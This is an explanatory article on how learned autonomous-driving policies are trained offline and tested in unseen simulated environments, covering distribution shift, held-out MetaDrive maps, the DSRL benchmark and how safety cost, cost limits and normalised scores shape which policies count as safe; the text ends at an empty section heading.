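# Testing learned driving policies in unseen environments: generalisation, safety cost and the limits of certification

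## Learned driving policies and how they are tested

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that decides how to drive. It is a function that maps the car's observations either to steering, braking and acceleration or to a path for the next few seconds. In a learned policy, the function is usually a neural network, which engineers fit to examples of driving instead of writing rules by hand. Many such policies learn from a fixed set of recorded drives and then have to cope with roads, traffic and events that the recordings do not contain. Developers test them, mostly in simulation, to find out how well they drive in such conditions and how often they do something dangerous.

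### What goes in and what comes out

Automated vehicles have traditionally used separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, note that this makes a system easier to inspect but lets errors pass from one module to the next. End-to-end systems are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving actions. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a network from the late 1980s that, like NVIDIA's later DAVE-2, turned camera images into steering.

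*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes in full a small policy for driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Twenty times a second, the network receives the last quarter-second of forward-camera images and laser-scanner range measurements, together with the car's speed and acceleration and 25 points along the centre of the lane ahead. It outputs throttle and brake values between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1. The lane points come from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, which a real car would have to determine.

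Larger systems take in images from several cameras, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's state, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Most recent systems output a trajectory, and a conventional controller operates the pedals and steering wheel.

### Learning from recordings

Offline training means learning from a fixed set of recorded drives, without trying any actions in the environment. Imitation learning is the more common method. For each recorded moment, the network outputs an action, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the average difference between its actions and the recorded driver's. The simplest version is called behaviour cloning. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, describes it as the dominant approach, and *DriveMLP* (2026) gives the main reason,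 which is that it scales well to large collections of human driving. Developers now often refine the resulting policy with other kinds of feedback. Plain imitation does not take into account whether an outcome was good or bad, so if the recorded driver ran a red light, the policy learns to do the same.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of recordings, with a score, called the reward, attached to each action. Each entry holds a situation, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next situation. From these the algorithm estimates how much total reward each possible action would eventually bring, and it shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. The method is attractive because the resulting policy may depart from what the recorded driver did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the standard tutorial on the subject,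 points out that this involves "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the driver had braked at a given moment. The recordings don't contain the answers, and an algorithm that favours actions with high estimates will also favour some whose estimates are high by mistake.

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Toyota researchers Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained a camera-only policy on simulated drives that included many collisions. The policy crashed in 29.9% of a set of dangerous test scenes when the training objective included a term that held it close to expert-like driving, and in 87.3% without that term.

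Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, showed that with perfect expert recordings, and no further assumptions about the environment, offline reinforcement learning has no advantage over copying the expert. It does better when the recordings are noisy or mediocre, when reward arrives only at the end of a task, or when only a few situations require exactly the right action. Driving arguably fits the last description, since on an empty straight road many slightly different actions work equally well.

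Ordinary reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, so a car learning this way on real roads would sometimes crash. Levine and colleagues list driving among the fields where collecting experience like this is dangerous, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call exploring unknown actions on real roads unfeasible. Training in a simulator removes the danger, but Noguchi and Yamamoto found that photorealistic simulation needs so much computation that repeated training runs are slow.

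### Distribution shift

A drawback of offline training is that the policy learns in one set of situations and drives in another. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

Part of the shift comes from the policy's own actions. If it steers a few centimetres off the lane centre, the next camera image looks slightly unlike anything in the recordings, because the recorded driver stayed in the centre. The next action is then likely to be a little worse, and the errors can build up until the car leaves the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) demonstrated this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, using a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained on a human's laps kept driving the kart off the track, and adding more human laps did not help because the laps were all very similar and hardly ever showed how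 to recover from a mistake.

The same paper gives the arithmetic, which builds on earlier work by two of its authors. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and a drive lasts T decisions. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the expected number would be about Tε. But a mistake at any step may cause mistakes at all the remaining steps, so the expected number can grow as large as T²ε. At Kieto's rate of twenty decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 1,200. For an error rate of one in ten thousand (an invented figure), Tε is 0.12 and T²ε is 144.

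As a remedy, Ross and colleagues let the policy drive, had the expert label the situations it got into, added these to the data and trained the policy again. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. This method brings the growth in mistakes back to roughly linear in T when the expert can recover quickly from the policy's errors, but it requires the policy to drive during training, which offline training rules out.

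In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions vary smoothly, as a steering angle does, a learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and it concerns smooth policies without elaborate randomness. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid the problem, as can training on recordings that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

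All of these are worst cases. Kieto's policy, trained on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving, drove for hours without a collision on roads with no other traffic, including routes held out of training. Kieto also saw it recover from large deviations. The training recordings began slightly off the lane centre, which may have helped.

The rest of the shift between training and use comes from the driving environment. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, treat road type and traffic density as a context that can change, so the same action in the same situation may have a different result. They add that the recorded drivers may have been poor ones, so the data may not fully cover good driving. Xu and colleagues observe that critical events are scarce in any recording of real traffic. *Beyond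 Policy Support* (2026) singles out interactions with other road users. A lane change and the speed of the car behind may each be ordinary, while the recordings contain almost no examples of the two together.

A policy that copes with new situations generalises. The fall in its performance from familiar scenarios to unseen ones is its generalisation gap.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's proposed actions with a recording without carrying them out. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action changes what it observes next. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that the policy's actions can also change how surrounding road users behave.

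Open-loop tests are easy to run, but they cannot detect the accumulation of errors described above, because the recording puts the car back on the expert's path at every step. Kieto's policy missed the recorded steering by an average of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, but Kieto does not treat this as evidence that the policy can drive. Comparison with the expert also ignores much of what matters on the road. Yang and colleagues describe two trajectories that score the same because they are equally far from the expert's, although one is smooth and the other is full of needless hard braking.

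Closed-loop tests are divided into episodes, each a single test drive that ends when the car reaches its destination, fails or runs out of time. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet the benchmark's definition of success. Definitions differ, so a car that clips a kerb but still reaches its destination may pass one benchmark and fail another.

### Reward, cost and the limit

Success rates don't show how a policy trades speed against danger, so researchers keep two scores. Utility reward measures whether the policy carries out the driving task. Lin and colleagues, working in the MetaDrive simulator, reward forward progress, speed and arrival. Safety cost is a non-negative score that adds up unsafe events, which in their work are collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

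The formal model that holds both is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations, or states; the possible actions; the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each next state; a reward r and a cost c for every step; and the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The task, in the form that Liu and colleagues use, is to find the policy π that solves:

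maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ κ

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, the sums run over the steps of an episode, E is the average over the episodes the policy might produce, and κ (kappa) is the cost limit. The aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward on average while keeping its average cost per episode within that limit.

Subtracting a penalty for each crash from the reward is simpler because it keeps a single score, but it goes wrong in the following example, which uses invented numbers. A policy at a junction earns more reward for crossing quickly, and each crash subtracts 1.

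| Policy | Average reward | Crash risk per crossing | Score with a penalty of 100 per crash | Score with a penalty of 200 per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quick | 10 | 2% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Reckless | 10 | 3.1% | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The quick policy scores higher than the cautious one when the penalty is 100 but lower when it is 200, even though the driving is the same. Worse, at a penalty of 100 the cautious and reckless policies both score 6.9, so a developer who sees only that score cannot tell whether one crossing in a thousand ends in a crash or thirty-one do.

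If the scores are kept separate and κ is set at 0.005, or five crashes per thousand crossings, the cautious policy is the only one in the table that complies. But the limit applies to an average. A policy that picks the quick crossing at random one time in five, and the cautious one otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0048, so it also complies. Its average reward of 7.6 is higher than the cautious policy's, but it runs a 2% risk of a crash on about one crossing in five. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

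Real tests show the same trade-off. Noguchi and Yamamoto tested their policies in 137 scenes of ordinary traffic and in 20 safety-critical scenarios, where a wrong action soon leads to a crash, for instance when another vehicle blocks the lane. One policy covered 72.0% of its route on average in ordinary traffic and crashed in 74.7% of the safety-critical episodes, while another covered only 16.0% and crashed in 17.9%. The first policy ranks higher, at 18.2 against 13.1, on a combined measure that multiplies route completion by the share of safety-critical episodes without a collision. It ranks lower on a second combined measure, which uses only collision rates. A heavier penalty does not reliably make a policy safer. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty for a crash or for leaving the road or route from 5 to 10 cut the safety-critical crash rate from 46.2% to 28.1%, but at a penalty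 of 20 the crash rate rose again to 37.2% and the car also completed less of its route.

Anyone relying on a low safety cost figure needs to know whether it holds in new situations or only at junctions like the recorded ones. They also need to know which events the figure counts, how heavily it weights them, and what limit it is judged against. Finally, they need to know how much assurance the test gives. Even the quick policy at the invented junction, with its 2% risk of a crash per crossing, would get through twenty test crossings without a crash about two times in three.

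## How unseen driving scenarios are built and held out

A test scenario is unseen if the policy was not trained on it. Unseen scenarios range from a familiar roundabout with the other cars in new positions to a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car whose policy was trained on recordings that contain only vehicles. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What changes in the test | What stays the same | Example |
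|---|---|---|
| Positions of other vehicles | The road and the amount of traffic | A known roundabout, with cars arriving at different moments |
| Map | The program that makes the maps, and its settings | Familiar types of junction and curve in a new arrangement |
| Traffic density or grip | The types of road and road user | Traffic 1.5 times as dense as in the recordings |
| City or data source | The basic task of reaching a destination | Roads and traffic from another town |
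| Kind of event | Possibly the road and all the other traffic | A pedestrian, where training included only vehicles |

The order is only rough, since an empty road on a new map may be easier than a familiar road at rush hour. But the differences matter a great deal when a developer reports that a policy "generalises". In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) observed that a policy trained in one town often fails in another. They blamed this partly on simulators that have only a few hand-made maps, and built one that generates its own maps.

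### Many environments instead of one

The constrained Markov decision process, as Liu and colleagues define it, describes a single driving environment. To describe many, researchers give each environment a label ω (omega), called its context. The context stands for whatever stays fixed during a drive but differs between drives, such as the map, the traffic density and the grip of the road. Each context has its own process:

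M_ω = (S, A, P_ω, r, c, μ_ω)

The states S, actions A, reward r and cost c are the same in every context ω. Only the probabilities μ_ω of the starting states and the probabilities P_ω of each next state depend on the context. For example, a slippery road changes P_ω.

Developers choose one set of contexts for training, Ω_train, and another for testing, Ω_test, with no context in both. In offline training, every recording comes from Ω_train. If C(π, ω) is the average cost per episode of policy π in context ω, the generalisation gap in safety cost is:

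average of C(π, ω) over Ω_test − average of C(π, ω) over Ω_train

A positive gap means the policy drives more dangerously in new contexts. For success rates, the same subtraction gives a negative number when performance falls.

The car usually cannot measure ω directly. Cameras or laser sensors can detect a roundabout, but there may be no sign that the road is slippery until the car begins to slide. The policy therefore needs either to recognise the change from its observations or to drive in a way that is safe in several contexts.

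Training and test sets with no contexts in common may still be very alike. If both come from the same map generator, the gap between training and test performance arises because the policy was trained on only a sample of what the generator can produce, and a larger sample should shrink it. If the test contexts come from a different source, adding more training contexts from the original generator may not help at all.

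An average over contexts can hide large differences between them, just as an average over drives can hide the risky ones. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports results by type of road. One comparison policy, trained with exact penalty optimisation, reached its destination in 94% of drives past a joining ramp, 86% at intersections, 72% at roundabouts and 52% on sharp left turns, an average of 76% over the four. Hu and colleagues explain that this policy often left its lane to avoid hitting other vehicles.

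### How MetaDrive builds a map

MetaDrive is a driving simulator that gives up realistic images for speed. It runs at up to 300 steps a second on an ordinary PC, which makes it practical to train on a great many maps. Its generator assembles each map from road blocks. Li and colleagues describe seven types: straight roads, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-intersections and four-way intersections. Every block has one or more sockets, short pieces of straight road where another block can attach. A T-intersection has three and a roundabout has four.

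To make a map of n blocks, the generator works as follows:

1. It picks a type of block at random, with equal chances for each type.
2. It picks random values for the block's parameters, such as the number of lanes, their width and the curvature of the road.
3. It chooses one socket on the new block and one on the existing network, and rotates the new block so that the two line up.
4. It checks whether any lane of the new block would cross the existing roads.
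5. If there is no crossing, it attaches the block and starts on the next one. If there is a crossing, it throws the block away and draws another, up to a fixed number of tries.
6. If every try fails, it removes the most recent block from the network and continues from the earlier, smaller map.

When a map reaches a dead end, the generator has to go back one block to get a different place to build from. A dead end can occur when several curves in a row bend the road back towards itself until nothing fits on the remaining socket. The generator stops when the map has n blocks.

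A developer can also fix the order of the blocks with a string of letters. The string "SCS" always gives a straight road, a curve and another straight road, and only the parameters of each block vary.

The simulator then adds traffic. On generated maps, the other vehicles follow a simple rule-based driver model, so they respond to the car under test. By default they stay still until that car comes near, which produces more encounters than if they had already driven away. The traffic density setting controls how many vehicles there are, but the relationship is not simple. In an example in *Environments*, a page of MetaDrive's documentation, ten maps averaged 8.0 vehicles at a density of 0.1 and 43.4 at 0.5. Comparisons of tests in "denser" traffic therefore need the number of vehicles as well as the setting. For safety experiments, the simulator can also scatter traffic cones, barriers and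 broken-down vehicles on the road.

The policies that Li and colleagues trained received 240 simulated laser distances with a range of 50 metres, the car's own speed, heading and position between the road edges, and the direction of checkpoints along the route. They received no images, so a new map changed the geometry of the road and the traffic but brought no new lighting, weather or vehicle appearance. The generated scenes also had no pedestrians or cyclists, and holding out more maps would not add them, because a test can contain only what the generator can make.

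### Separating training maps from test maps

The generator's random choices all follow from a seed, a whole number that starts its random number sequence, so the same seed with the same settings gives the same map. A developer can therefore hold out maps by reserving some seeds for testing. The example in MetaDrive's documentation uses 1,000 scenarios for training (seeds 1000 to 1999) and 200 for testing (seeds 0 to 199). It also randomises the width and number of lanes and the policy's type of car. In a sample of 50 training maps, every map had a different lane width, and the policy had to handle five types of car.

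Different seeds give different maps, but the maps may still be similar. Seven types of block allow 7³ = 343 sequences of three. If all were equally common, about 95% of new three-block maps would repeat a sequence found among 1,000 training maps. The curves, dimensions and joints would still differ, so a policy could not get through the new maps by memorisation alone. But a good result on such maps mostly shows that the policy can cope with new versions of familiar layouts.

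Reusing a seed with different settings creates a less obvious overlap. The documentation shows three-block and five-block maps made from the same seeds, and the smaller map is often part of the larger one or has a similar structure. If a developer trained a policy on three-block maps and tested it on five-block maps with the same seeds, the policy might already have practised on the first part of many of the test roads, even though the test would seem to use longer, harder ones.

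A developer can make the test harder by separating the training and test ranges of a setting, as well as the seeds. MetaDrive's documentation suggests training with wheel friction between 1.0 and 1.4 and testing with friction between 0.6 and 1.0, so that test cars have less grip than training cars. In a demonstration of friction's effect, a car with a rule-based driver on a curved road reached its destination at a friction of 1.2 but ran off the road at 0.1.

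### What more training maps achieved

The experiments that Li and colleagues published in 2021 and revised in 2022 still clearly show how the choice of training maps affects a test, although the policies learned by trial and error in the simulator and not from recordings. The researchers trained policies on map sets of different sizes, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic). They then tested each policy on held-out maps and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

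Policies trained on a single map did much better on that map than on the test maps. As the number of training maps grew, policies reached the destination in a steadily larger share of test drives, and crashed or left the road far less often. With enough training maps, they did as well in testing as in training. Both algorithms showed this pattern, as expected if the gap came from training on too few of the generator's maps.

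In a separate experiment on safety cost, the researchers placed obstacles at random on the road. Each collision added 1 to the cost but did not end the drive, so the policy could collide again. They trained one set of policies by subtracting the cost from the reward, and another by adjusting the size of the penalty during training to bring the cost down to a limit. When trained on only a few maps, both kinds of policy had a low cost on those maps and a high cost on new ones. Training on more varied maps reduced the cost on new maps.

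Training can enforce a cost limit only in the contexts it has access to. A policy that stays within the limit on five training maps may have learned where the hazards on those maps tend to be, and its training cost would not reveal this.

### From generated maps to recorded traffic

The simulator can also load roads and traffic from recordings of real driving. Li and colleagues selected 1,000 cases for training and 100 other cases for testing from recordings released by Waymo, the robotaxi company. When they trained SAC policies on more of the recorded cases, performance on the test cases improved, as it had on generated maps.

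Once training included more than 100 cases, the policies did slightly better on the test cases than on the training cases. The researchers suggest this was because people had carefully selected the test cases, while the training cases came from raw data and included some that were noisy or invalid. A generalisation gap near zero may therefore mean only that the test was easier. Measuring the gap properly requires test and training sets of about equal difficulty.

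Training on more generated maps did not improve the PPO policies' results on the Waymo cases. The extra maps taught the policies to handle more of what the generator produces, but the recorded Waymo roads differ from the generated ones.

In a third experiment, they kept the training set at 100 cases and varied the share that came from Waymo (0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%). As the share rose, the SAC policies succeeded more often on the Waymo test cases. They succeeded less often in training, and the researchers conclude from this that the recorded cases were harder. Because each recorded case replaced a generated one, the experiment does not show whether adding generated maps to existing recordings helps.

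Li and colleagues conclude that the simulator's training scenarios need to resemble real ones for the results to carry over to reality. The experiments support this, but they do not isolate what has to be similar, because road layout and traffic behaviour changed at the same time. The recorded vehicles repeated their original movements whatever the policy did, whereas the vehicles on generated maps reacted to it. All of the tests also used simulated sensors and a simulated car, so they measure how well policies transfer from generated roads to recorded ones, but not from simulation to a real street.

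Li and colleagues kept the Waymo training and test cases from overlapping, but separate cases can come from the same neighbourhood or even the same junction, so the test locations may not be new to the policy. To test whether a policy can cope with a new city, a developer has to leave every recording from that city out of training.

### What published tests hold out

Researchers who use the same simulator train and test policies in quite different ways. Some use a single road for both and change only the starting positions of the other vehicles for each drive. A perfect arrival rate in such a test is evidence only of how the policy handles new traffic on that road.

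Hu and colleagues trained their policies on 20 generated maps and tested them on 20 others. The maps had three lanes with 12 vehicles per kilometre in each, and most blocks contained an accident scene. The researchers ran 10 groups of 20 test drives, picking a test map at random for each drive. The policy trained with their method reached its destination in 91% of drives with an average safety cost of 1.31, compared with 71% and 15.25 for the policy trained with ordinary PPO.

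The test does use new maps, and a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. But there are only 20 maps, and 200 drives on 20 maps are less informative about other roads than 200 drives on 200 maps, because a layout that happens to suit the policy will come up about ten times. Hu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in their policy's success rate between groups. All the groups drew on the same 20 maps, so that figure does not show how much the result would change with another 20.

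The most important case for offline training is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of recordings and test tasks that Liu and colleagues released. Nine of its 38 tasks involve driving in MetaDrive, and together they include 9,000 recorded drives. The nine tasks combine three road types with three traffic levels. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) calls the collection well-established, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still used the nine driving tasks in November 2026.

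An appendix by Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sets out how these tasks are configured. All have three blocks and three lanes, and each type of road has a fixed sequence of blocks:

| Road | Blocks, in order | Traffic density settings |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Straight, curve, straight | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 |
| Medium | Intersection, straight, T-intersection | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 |
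| Hard | T-intersection, exit ramp, roundabout | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 |

In DSRL, the developer uses a single task name to load both the recordings for training and the simulated environment for testing. The instructions do not set aside any maps for testing. Koirala and colleagues write that the environment randomises the traffic and the layout of the map, so a test drive may well take place on a road that is not in the recordings. But that road will have the same blocks in the same order, with the same traffic density setting. Exact repeats are also hard to check for, because the recordings contain observations, actions, rewards, costs and end-of-drive markers, but not the map or its seed.

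A good score on one of these tasks is therefore evidence that a policy can drive safely in the kind of situation its recordings came from. This is useful to know because learning safe driving from mixed recordings is hard, but the task is a weak test of generalisation. Liu and colleagues list safety, reward, generalisation and resistance to misleading data as the four criteria for judging a method, but say that their benchmark concentrates on safety and reward. Their tools for testing generalisation alter the recordings, for instance by removing some of the drives that combined high reward with low cost, but leave the test roads unchanged.

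A developer can still use the nine tasks to test a policy in unseen contexts by training it on one task and testing it on the others. Koirala and colleagues did this with two policies, one trained on the easy road with sparse traffic and the other on the hard road with dense traffic, using 20 drives for each result. The policy trained on the hard road earned more reward on easier roads than on its own. The policy trained on the easy road earned less reward as the roads became more complex and the traffic denser, but its reward fell more on the medium roads than on the hard ones. A benchmark's difficulty labels therefore do not reliably indicate how unfamiliar a road will be to a particular policy.

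Both policies kept their average cost within the limits everywhere. This is encouraging, but 20 drives would often miss a rare failure, and a car that makes little progress on an unfamiliar road has fewer chances to hit something. The limits were also fairly generous. Even the strictest allowed an average cost of 10 per drive, so a policy could commit violations and still comply.

Developers can also create overlap between training and testing. If they try several settings and keep the ones that score best on the test maps, the test has become part of the training, even though no map appears in both. Koirala and colleagues, for example, relaxed a restriction on their policy's choice of actions for most of a group of DSRL robot tasks "to enhance performance against baselines", but not for the driving tasks. The usual precaution is to choose settings on a third set of maps and use the test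 maps only after the policy is final. With a generator that can produce any number of maps, this needs little more than another range of seeds.

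## How safety cost is computed and reported beside reward

The result of a safety test depends on what the simulator counts as unsafe, even when the training and test maps have nothing in common. Researchers using MetaDrive have counted different things, so the same drive can receive very different costs.

### Counting unsafe events

In the safe-driving task that Li and colleagues built, the cost rises by 1 at every time step in which the car is colliding with another vehicle, an obstacle, a pavement or a building. The nine driving tasks in DSRL run in the same simulator, but Liu and colleagues add cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new method on those nine tasks but list only collisions and off-road driving as sources of cost. Readers therefore cannot be sure from a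 task's name alone what its reported cost includes.

Tests also differ in what happens after a crash. Li and colleagues ended the drive at the first crash in their main generalisation experiments, but let the car continue in the safe-driving task.

An invented drive shows how much these choices matter. The simulator runs at ten time steps a second. The car speeds for 3 seconds, hits a broken-down vehicle and stays in contact with it for 0.4 seconds. It then drives on, runs off the road for 0.8 seconds, speeds for another 2 seconds and reaches its destination.

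| What adds 1 to the cost | Total if the drive continues after the crash | Total if the crash ends the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Each separate collision | 1 | 1 |
| Each time step in collision | 4 | 1 |
| Each time step in collision or off the road | 12 | 1 |
| Each time step in collision, off the road or speeding | 62 | 31 |

A policy that always drove like this would meet a cost limit of 10 under the first two definitions if its drives continued, and exceed it under the other two. In the bottom row, speeding accounts for 50 of the 62 points, so a developer could remove four fifths of the cost by eliminating speeding, without preventing any collisions.

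The totals also depend on how many steps the simulator runs per second. At twenty steps a second, every total in the middle column except the first would double. Step length can affect training too. Liu and colleagues found that many methods stayed within the limit on robot tasks in one simulator but exceeded it on almost identical tasks in another. They suggest that the second simulator's longer episodes and shorter time steps made training harder.

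Ending the drive at the first crash makes the safety cost look smaller because it leaves out anything that would have happened later. The crash then shows up mainly as lost reward. In MetaDrive, the car earns roughly one point per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for arriving. It loses 5 points if the drive ends in a crash or off the road. The reward column therefore partly reflects safety, even in a test that reports safety separately.

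Discounting complicates the cost further by giving later events less weight. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, define the cost they want to limit as E[Σ γᵗcₜ], where the discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the value Li and colleagues used in training, and ten steps a second, a time step in collision is weighted 0.37 if it comes ten seconds into the drive and 0.05 if it comes after thirty. Discounting makes the mathematics of long drives easier, but a crash near the destination is as bad as one near the start. Benchmarks usually report the undiscounted sum. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, for instance, states its general training problem with a discounted cost but evaluates policies on the undiscounted cost. A policy can therefore stay within a limit on discounted cost while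 exceeding the same limit on undiscounted cost.

### What the count leaves out

A cost that counts the time steps a car spends in contact with something does not measure how hard the car hits it. Suppose a car nudges a traffic cone at 5 km/h and pushes it along for two seconds. At ten steps a second, the cost is 20. If the same car strikes another vehicle at 80 km/h and bounces clear within a tenth of a second, the cost is only 1, although the car had 256 times as much kinetic energy. Someone comparing two policies by this cost could therefore prefer the one with the worse crashes.

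The cost also does not account for fault. A car that drives into the back of a queue gets the same cost as one that is hit from behind while waiting at a junction. This is a particular problem in tests that replay recorded traffic, because the recorded vehicles cannot react. If the policy brakes where the original driver did not, the vehicle behind may hit the car. Such collisions may still be worth counting, since a good driver avoids some crashes that would be someone else's fault. But when both kinds are added into one total, readers cannot tell whether the policy or the simulated traffic drove badly.

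The safety cost does not count near misses, so it is zero whether the car passes a cyclist with two metres to spare or two centimetres. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of why margins matter. In a simplified MetaDrive task, a car earned more reward for going faster but incurred a penalty above a speed of 10. The cost was the same at 8 as at 10, but at 10 a slight increase in speed broke the limit. A policy trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. A policy trained on a wider range of safe drives settled at a speed with some margin below it.

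Researchers can measure near misses directly. Brahmanage and Kumar did so for ships in the Singapore Strait, where they trained policies on recorded voyages and reported how often a ship came into close quarters with others. The rate was 0.30 for the recorded expert voyages and 0.11 for the policy with the fewest encounters, but that policy had a success rate of zero. Their own method had a close-quarters rate of 0.26 and a success rate of 88%. As with collisions, a low near-miss rate means little without the success rate.

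### Normalised reward and normalised cost

Raw totals are hard to compare between tasks, because a longer road offers more reward and more chances to crash. DSRL therefore rescales both scores. For a policy π with average reward R_π and average cost C_π per drive, the formulas are:

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards found for the task, and κ is the cost limit. The small number ε prevents division by zero when the limit is zero, and is otherwise zero. When the limit is above zero, the normalised cost is the average cost divided by the limit, so a policy with an average cost of 7 and a limit of 10 has a normalised cost of 0.7.

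The reward scale comes from results on the task, but the researcher picks the limit that sets the cost scale. Tightening that limit from 10 to 5 doubles every policy's normalised cost without any retraining, and leaves its normalised reward unchanged.

A normalised reward of 0.5 means that the car's average reward lay halfway between the lowest and highest totals on record, not that it covered half the route or arrived in half its drives. The highest total, r_max, may come from a dangerous drive because it is chosen regardless of safety cost. Liu and colleagues observe that in most of the driving data sets, the highest reward on record rises as the cost rises. A policy that keeps to a strict cost limit may therefore be unable to reach a normalised reward of 1.

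Normalised reward can also fall below zero. In DSRL's own tests, one method averaged a normalised reward of −0.06 and a normalised cost of 0.06 across the nine driving tasks. It counts as safe even though it earned less reward than the least rewarding recorded drive.

Li and colleagues prefer the success rate for comparing policies on unseen maps, because reward varies so much between scenes with road length and traffic. DSRL's main results do not include a success rate, so they do not show how often the car arrived. This is a serious gap for a driving test, but researchers could fill it with almost no extra work, since the simulator already records arrivals.

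### The limit decides who is safe

By convention, a policy is "safe" on one of these benchmarks if its normalised cost is at most 1. The label depends on the cost limit, and researchers using the same simulator have chosen different limits. Li and colleagues trained their policies with a limit of 1. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduced a method called FOCAL in November 2026, used a limit of 5 for driving. Wang and Zhang used 10 in the same month. Liu and colleagues averaged the normalised costs from three limits (10, 20 and 40). Brahmanage and Kumar also averaged over three limits and treat a normalised cost above 1 as unsafe.

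The table applies these limits to an imaginary policy with an average cost of 7 per drive.

| Limits taken from | Limit on average cost | Normalised cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 7.0 | No |
| FOCAL | 5 | 1.4 | No |
| Wang and Zhang | 10 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 10, 20 and 40, averaged | 0.41 | Yes |

The comparison with the first row is only approximate, because Li and colleagues count fewer kinds of event. At ten steps a second, with one point for each step in violation, a limit of 10 allows an average of one second of collision, off-road driving or speeding per drive.

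Averaging over several limits weakens the label further. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 15 whatever limit its developer sets. Against limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so the policy passes even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. Plain behaviour cloning on all the recordings produces a policy of this kind, because the limit isn't used in training. For such a policy, averaging over the three limits is equivalent to setting a single limit of about 17. Liu and colleagues chose the procedure to test how well a method adapts to different requirements, which is reasonable, but reporting the three results separately would show this better.

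An average over tasks can also hide a high cost on one of them. In DSRL's tests, one method had an average normalised cost of 0.80 over the nine driving tasks, but 2.41 on the medium road with dense traffic.

Differences in the cost limit do not seem to explain every disagreement between papers. Multiplying the normalised cost by the limit gives the average cost, but even average costs differ widely for FISOR, an earlier method that both November 2026 papers use for comparison. On the easy road with dense traffic, Wang and Zhang report a normalised cost of 1.26 with a limit of 10, or an average cost of 12.6. The FOCAL paper reports 0.25 with a limit of 5, or an average cost of 1.25. FISOR's average cost is thus about ten times higher in the first test, where it is unsafe even under the looser limit, than in the second, where it is safe. Its normalised reward also differs (0.52 against 0.36),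 so the two groups evidently tested policies that drove differently. Each result comes from three training runs with 20 test drives per run, and the gap could be due to training settings, software or chance. A published "safe" label therefore applies to particular trained policies in a particular test, and extending it to the method as a whole is risky.

These methods also aim for a stricter standard than the benchmark checks. Wang and Zhang formally seek a policy with a cost of exactly zero, but count an average of 10 as success. FOCAL's training distinguishes states from which the car can still avoid every future violation from states where it is too late. The FOCAL paper states that the benchmark tests only the average cost per drive and does not establish that the policy meets the constraint in each state. It keeps the benchmark's rule so that others can compare results.

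### Low cost without much driving

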